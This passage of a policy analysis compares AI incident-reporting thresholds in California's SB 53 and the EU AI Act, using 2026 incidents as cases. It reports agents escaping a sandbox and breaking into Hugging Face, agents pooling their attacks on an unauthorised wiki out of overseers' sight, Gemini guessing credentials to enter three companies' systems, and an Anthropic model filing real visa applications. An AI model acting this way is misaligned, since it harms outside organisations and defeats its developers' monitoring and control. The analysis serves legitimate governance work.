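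The wiki did no damage and falls below the threshold of both laws, but of all the year's incidents it is the best argument for a warning-sign trigger. According to OpenAI's August report, unauthorised message boards were central to the Hugging Face break-in because they let agents that were supposed to work separately pool their discoveries and continue each other's attacks. The wiki showed the same behaviour months earlier on a public website. A regulator who had heard about it in the spring would have had reason, before July, to ask how OpenAI kept its agents apart.

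### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers had similar incidents. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, noted in early August that both Anthropic and OpenAI had revealed hacking incidents during security evaluations. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Huxiu reports that Muse Spark, a Meta model, also got into external systems during an evaluation. In September Google disclosed that, during a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model had found information online, guessed credentials and accessed the systems of three real companies.

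Google said the model believed those credentials were within the scope of the test. If so, the Gemini case would probably not meet SB 53's deception condition, since a model that misunderstands its instructions isn't deceiving anyone. The three companies were hacked either way. A condition based on deception can therefore lead a law to treat two nearly identical intrusions differently because of a fact that even the developer may find hard to establish.

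### What the authorities did

On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. By the end of that month, the AI Office had sent more than 30 providers its first formal information requests, which covered protection against security threats, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

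In November the Commission asked the same two companies more pointed questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator with a working reporting system would already know the number of incidents. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those declarations.

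California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit makes claims under public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes those two claims and none under SB 53, and neither Boone nor Xinhua mentions an SB 53 claim. This is unsurprising, since the state had already concluded that the break-in was not reportable.

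Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and ignored signs, weeks before the attack, that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. No reporting law had led it to disclose the higher number. The state says the company answered the subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

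OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and a new framework for disclosing misalignment.

The older law is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. Its penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could count in other ways, for instance by misleading statements, and reach a much larger sum. Bonta is also seeking an order to change OpenAI's practices, which would probably matter more to the company than the penalty. But a lawsuit comes after the event, and it gives the defendant's lawyers good reason to disclose as little as possible.

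### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

Critics such as Wiener, and Arnold and Llerena, regard the Hugging Face case as proof of a gap because the most serious known incident of its kind did not clearly trigger a duty to report in California. Someone who prefers a light law can draw the opposite lesson, because OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to the attack. SB 53 would have required little more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI later published far more.

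The second reading leaves out that Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The victim, security researchers and much of the industry were trying to trace the intrusion, so OpenAI could hardly have expected its part to stay secret. OpenAI also chose what to disclose and when. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI did not give a detailed timeline until late August, although some of that delay is fair, since a company needs time to investigate.

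Voluntary disclosure seems to work best when an incident would probably have become public anyway. The wiki incident had no victim to announce it, and because the site was dormant, there were no users to complain. The public learned of the agents because outsiders happened to look, and OpenAI's leadership then kept quiet for weeks. The gap between 80 and 27 incidents suggests that this was not an isolated lapse, though the figures come from one side of a lawsuit and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial.

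A legal duty to report would not have solved the whole problem, however. TNW points out that none of the monitoring in place had caught the agents on the wiki, and a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A deadline could have shortened the weeks between OpenAI's leaders learning of the wiki and the public hearing about it, but not the two months when the agents posted there unobserved.

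## Setting the threshold, contents and recipient of a report

Both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, and California's deception clause is the only provision in either that requires a report based on a warning sign. The advantage of waiting for harm is that a company and a regulator can both check whether someone died, whereas danger is a matter of judgement, and a firm that must report every danger will either report everything or argue about each case. But a report of a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. The state would also learn little from the report, since the government and the public would know about mass deaths anyway, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

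SB 53's whistleblower chapter does cover warning signs. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger arising from such a risk. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the company has no duty to report the same danger to Cal OES. The state may therefore learn of the danger from an employee, but it can't rely on the company to report it.

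### Ten incidents and an eight-step test

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how such thresholds work on real cases. They built a test of eight criteria, drawing on AI law and on older rules in public health, finance, nuclear safety and aviation. They applied it to ten incidents, checking at each step whether the test would have called for escalation and on what evidence, and varied the details to see when the result changed. They did not apply the EU and Californian triggers to the incidents, so their criticisms of the two laws rest on reading the texts, as they stood in April 2026, in light of the exercise. The study is therefore better evidence about how to design a threshold than about what either law has missed.

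Five incidents reached the highest level, "escalate". They included a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code for espionage, and sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok. Two got the lower level, "alert". The test discarded the other three:

- an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part;
- the Israeli military's reported use of AI to pick targets, because the test follows existing exemptions for military systems;
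- a school shooting by a user whose violent conversations OpenAI had allegedly flagged without alerting the authorities, because the AI could have revealed the danger but did not cause it.

The finding that matters most for a threshold concerns events that a developer can see but whose harm it cannot. If a thief copies a model's weights, or a model gives somebody real help with a biological weapon, the developer may well notice. Any deaths will happen somewhere else, perhaps much later, and possibly nobody will connect them to the model. A trigger that waits for harm may then never operate. Gomez and colleagues argue that three conditions together justify a report before harm:

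- there is little time in which to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely unless somebody acts;
- no single party can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself.

These conditions seem more useful to a legislator choosing which events to list than to a company judging one event, because nobody can say in the week after a theft how likely severe harm is. The World Health Organization's rules avoid this problem with a fixed list. A country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues themselves list three events that always call for escalation: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of weights, and the developer's loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as a loss of control.

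The exercise gives this list only modest support. None of the ten incidents was a theft of weights, and the one weapons case was discarded. The argument for the list rests mainly on logic and on the example of public health. The logic is strong for stolen weights, because nobody can recall a file once others have copied it.

Gomez and colleagues also misstate one detail of SB 53. They write that a theft of weights becomes reportable if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage, but that is the wider whistleblower definition from section 1107 of the Labor Code. The definition for the reporting duty includes only "death or bodily injury", as the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. If property damage counted, a developer would struggle to argue that any theft of weights was not reportable, since the weights are themselves valuable property. Under the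 actual wording, the developer can stay silent until somebody is hurt, so the criticism is stronger when applied to the statute itself.

Thresholds that assess each incident separately can also miss harms that build up. At the peak, Grok users produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. No single image would reach a high severity score, but the images together did. SB 53 counts casualties and damage from "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures in finance, requires firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

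Some harms have no separate incidents to combine. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. A duty to report this would apply every day, so a regulator would learn nothing new from the reports. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies track the rate and report abnormal rises, as banks do with fraud losses. This would need agreed categories and a reliable baseline, neither of which exists yet. It also fits better in a separate channel for everyday harms than in a law about catastrophe.

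### Proposals for a lower threshold

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of the information most likely to change the government's or the public's view of the risk. They suggest covering unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. They argue that the categories can be this broad because existing state laws require little information in a report, and they would reserve narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

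This seems right as a statement of purpose, but it would make a poor trigger on its own. A company would have to guess what officials already believe, and a company whose agents escape every week may stop finding escapes surprising. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency write the detailed rules, and their proposal depends heavily on the agency doing so.

OpenAI's proposal is much narrower. On 21 August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct "that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" makes this a kind of warning-sign trigger. The definition closely fits the Hugging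 Face break-in but little else. It leaves out a theft of OpenAI's own weights, help with a weapon, and agents that switch off the company's internal monitoring. The extension is also smaller than it sounds, because SB 53 already covers unreleased models.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and its change of mind drew suspicion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites chief executive Darren Kimura, who said large companies may be able to absorb the cost of such rules while competitors may not. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The concern about competitors has some force against a duty to monitor and secure every training run, but very little against a duty to report, since a short form takes any company a few hours. Moreover, in January 2026 LawAI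 counted only two companies publicly known to have crossed SB 53's compute threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, that OpenAI has now asked for national rules, including incident reporting. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak national rule could displace a stronger Californian one.

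State Senator Scott Wiener wanted a lower threshold from the start. A 2025 press release from his office listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents companies would have to report, and did not mention that anyone had to be injured. His earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. Under that bill, the state would have had a better claim to a report on the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the incident "demonstrably" increased that risk.

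Newsom has moved partway back towards Wiener's position. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On 18 November his office announced the resulting recommendations (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*), which the state's Government Operations Agency drew up after consulting four outside experts and Cal OES. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and let the state order an emergency shutdown.

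The announcement's list of proposals does not define the incidents that would become reportable, and that definition is the hard part. The legislature would have to write it, because SB 53 lets Cal OES make rules about equivalent federal standards but not about what counts as a critical safety incident.

On the day of Newsom's order, the research organisation GovAI published a more specific plan. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The table applies each proposed trigger to three cases. The answers are inferred from the wording, except for the state's own decision on Hugging Face.

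| Trigger | Hugging Face break-in | Weights stolen, nobody hurt | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No, according to the state | No | Probably not |
| Gomez and colleagues: weapons help, stolen weights or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Arnold and Llerena: whatever would most change the view of risk | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's request: conduct that could breach a third party's security and confidentiality | Yes | No | Probably not |
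| GovAI: near misses, including in internal use | Yes | Probably | Depends on how the law defines a near miss |

None of these triggers would cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require them to. Requiring developers to report may be the wrong approach anyway, because they often can't see what people do with a model that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting, which would not depend on the developer.

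### Objections to reporting earlier

Critics can fairly say that a lower threshold will flood the authorities with trivial reports. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. It was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one online. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic reported the episode itself. The harm was trivial, but the episode is less trivial as a warning, because the model got round an obstacle in a test by going onto the live internet, much as OpenAI's agents had.

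An event like that doesn't need a report within days. Arnold and Llerena suggest that only a small group of severe incidents requires a rapid response, and that companies could cover many of the others in periodic reports. They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate some of the information. The number of incidents looks manageable, since even the 80 or so losses of control in California's complaint against OpenAI would fit in one spreadsheet.

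The heavier burden may fall on the companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) warns that automated monitoring produces large numbers of alerts that people have to check, and that balancing sensitivity against workload may get harder as systems grow. It also cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A law that made every alert reportable would therefore produce many false alarms and still miss many real incidents. It makes more sense to require a report once someone at the company has confirmed the event.

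Vague wording is a more serious problem, and "deception" is the worst example. Gomez and colleagues considered and rejected intent as a criterion because investigators can rarely establish it when they first assess an incident. The WHO's rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. A drafter could follow them by describing what the model did, such as entering a computer system without permission, disabling a monitor, or copying its own weights. A developer can check its logs for these actions. The same rule would then cover the intrusions by Google's Gemini and by OpenAI's model, whatever either model "believed".

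The drawback is that a list of concrete acts goes out of date. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency a narrow power to revise the definitions, so that it could add new events and drop those that officials have come to understand well. Companies may reasonably dislike a duty that keeps changing, but without such a power California has to wait for a new statute each time, and its present list was out of date within seven months of taking effect.

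The most worrying objection is that companies will stop looking for incidents they would have to report. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that looks less will have fewer incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in basing a reporting duty on risk assessments, because a developer could skip them or do them badly. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments.

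California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents, but sets no minimum standard for doing so. The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Its signatories must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models in training would also help, and is the best part of its request.

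GovAI proposes adding rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. A safe harbour can let a careless company off lightly. Limiting it to near misses would mostly avoid this problem, because a near miss leaves no victim with a claim to see the company punished.

### How much a report should contain

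A Californian incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements in a paragraph. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

A signatory of the European Code must report far more than SB 53 requires, including a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. SB 53 does not require answers to the questions that Arnold and Llerena list about the Hugging Face incident: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it. Answering the last question would have revealed the message board that an OpenAI team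 had seen in May.

Short reports take less time from the people who understand an incident, who are usually also trying to contain it, and they make a low threshold easier to accept. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let a company send a simple notice when a full report would interfere with the response, and provide the details once the incident is over or when officials ask. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because nobody can know in advance which questions a form should include about a new kind of failure. GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that even the EU does not require outside investigations or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

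### Who receives the report and who may see it

Reports in California go to a portal run by the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. SB 53 exempts them from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and rival laboratories cannot use that law to obtain them. The legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is sound while a software flaw remains open, but much weaker a year later.

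The public will get at most a yearly summary. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because so few companies have to report, officials may find it hard to say anything useful without identifying one of them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which hosts the portal, doesn't give the number of reports received so far, and the law requires no figure before the first summary. In Europe, the Commission was still asking companies for such numbers in November.

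Public access to incident reports is more limited, but Cal OES or the Attorney General may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This power does not expressly cover the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers submit, normally every three months, and Cal OES must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Those summaries may contain the earliest signs of danger, because developers use their strongest models internally first. Arnold and Llerena criticise such limits in state laws because the federal government usually leads on national security and would need the information. They note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act already lets the EU exchange confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

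The recipient must also be able to understand the reports. LawAI warned that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour and needs specialised expertise to evaluate incidents. In a small sign of hiring, the office has since been joined by Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others. *Trust but Verify* lists how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, and says the state must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 already makes one of those choices, since it requires Cal OES to review every report from a developer but says only that it "may" review those from the public. That saves effort, but outsiders discovered the wiki, and a tip like theirs could go unread.

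The AI Office probably has more staff. The Commission planned for more than 140 people when it set up the office in 2024, though they were to cover all of its work, not only incidents. The office can also demand documents and fine a company, so it can follow up on a report that lacks detail in ways Cal OES cannot.

A federal reporting process may make both arguments about California moot. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. The federal government has more expertise in cyberattacks and weapons than any state, but a task force's demand isn't a statute with penalties. If the process produces a formal standard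 at least equivalent to California's, even in a guidance document, Cal OES could designate it under SB 53. Developers could then choose to report only to the federal government, and California might receive no reports from them.
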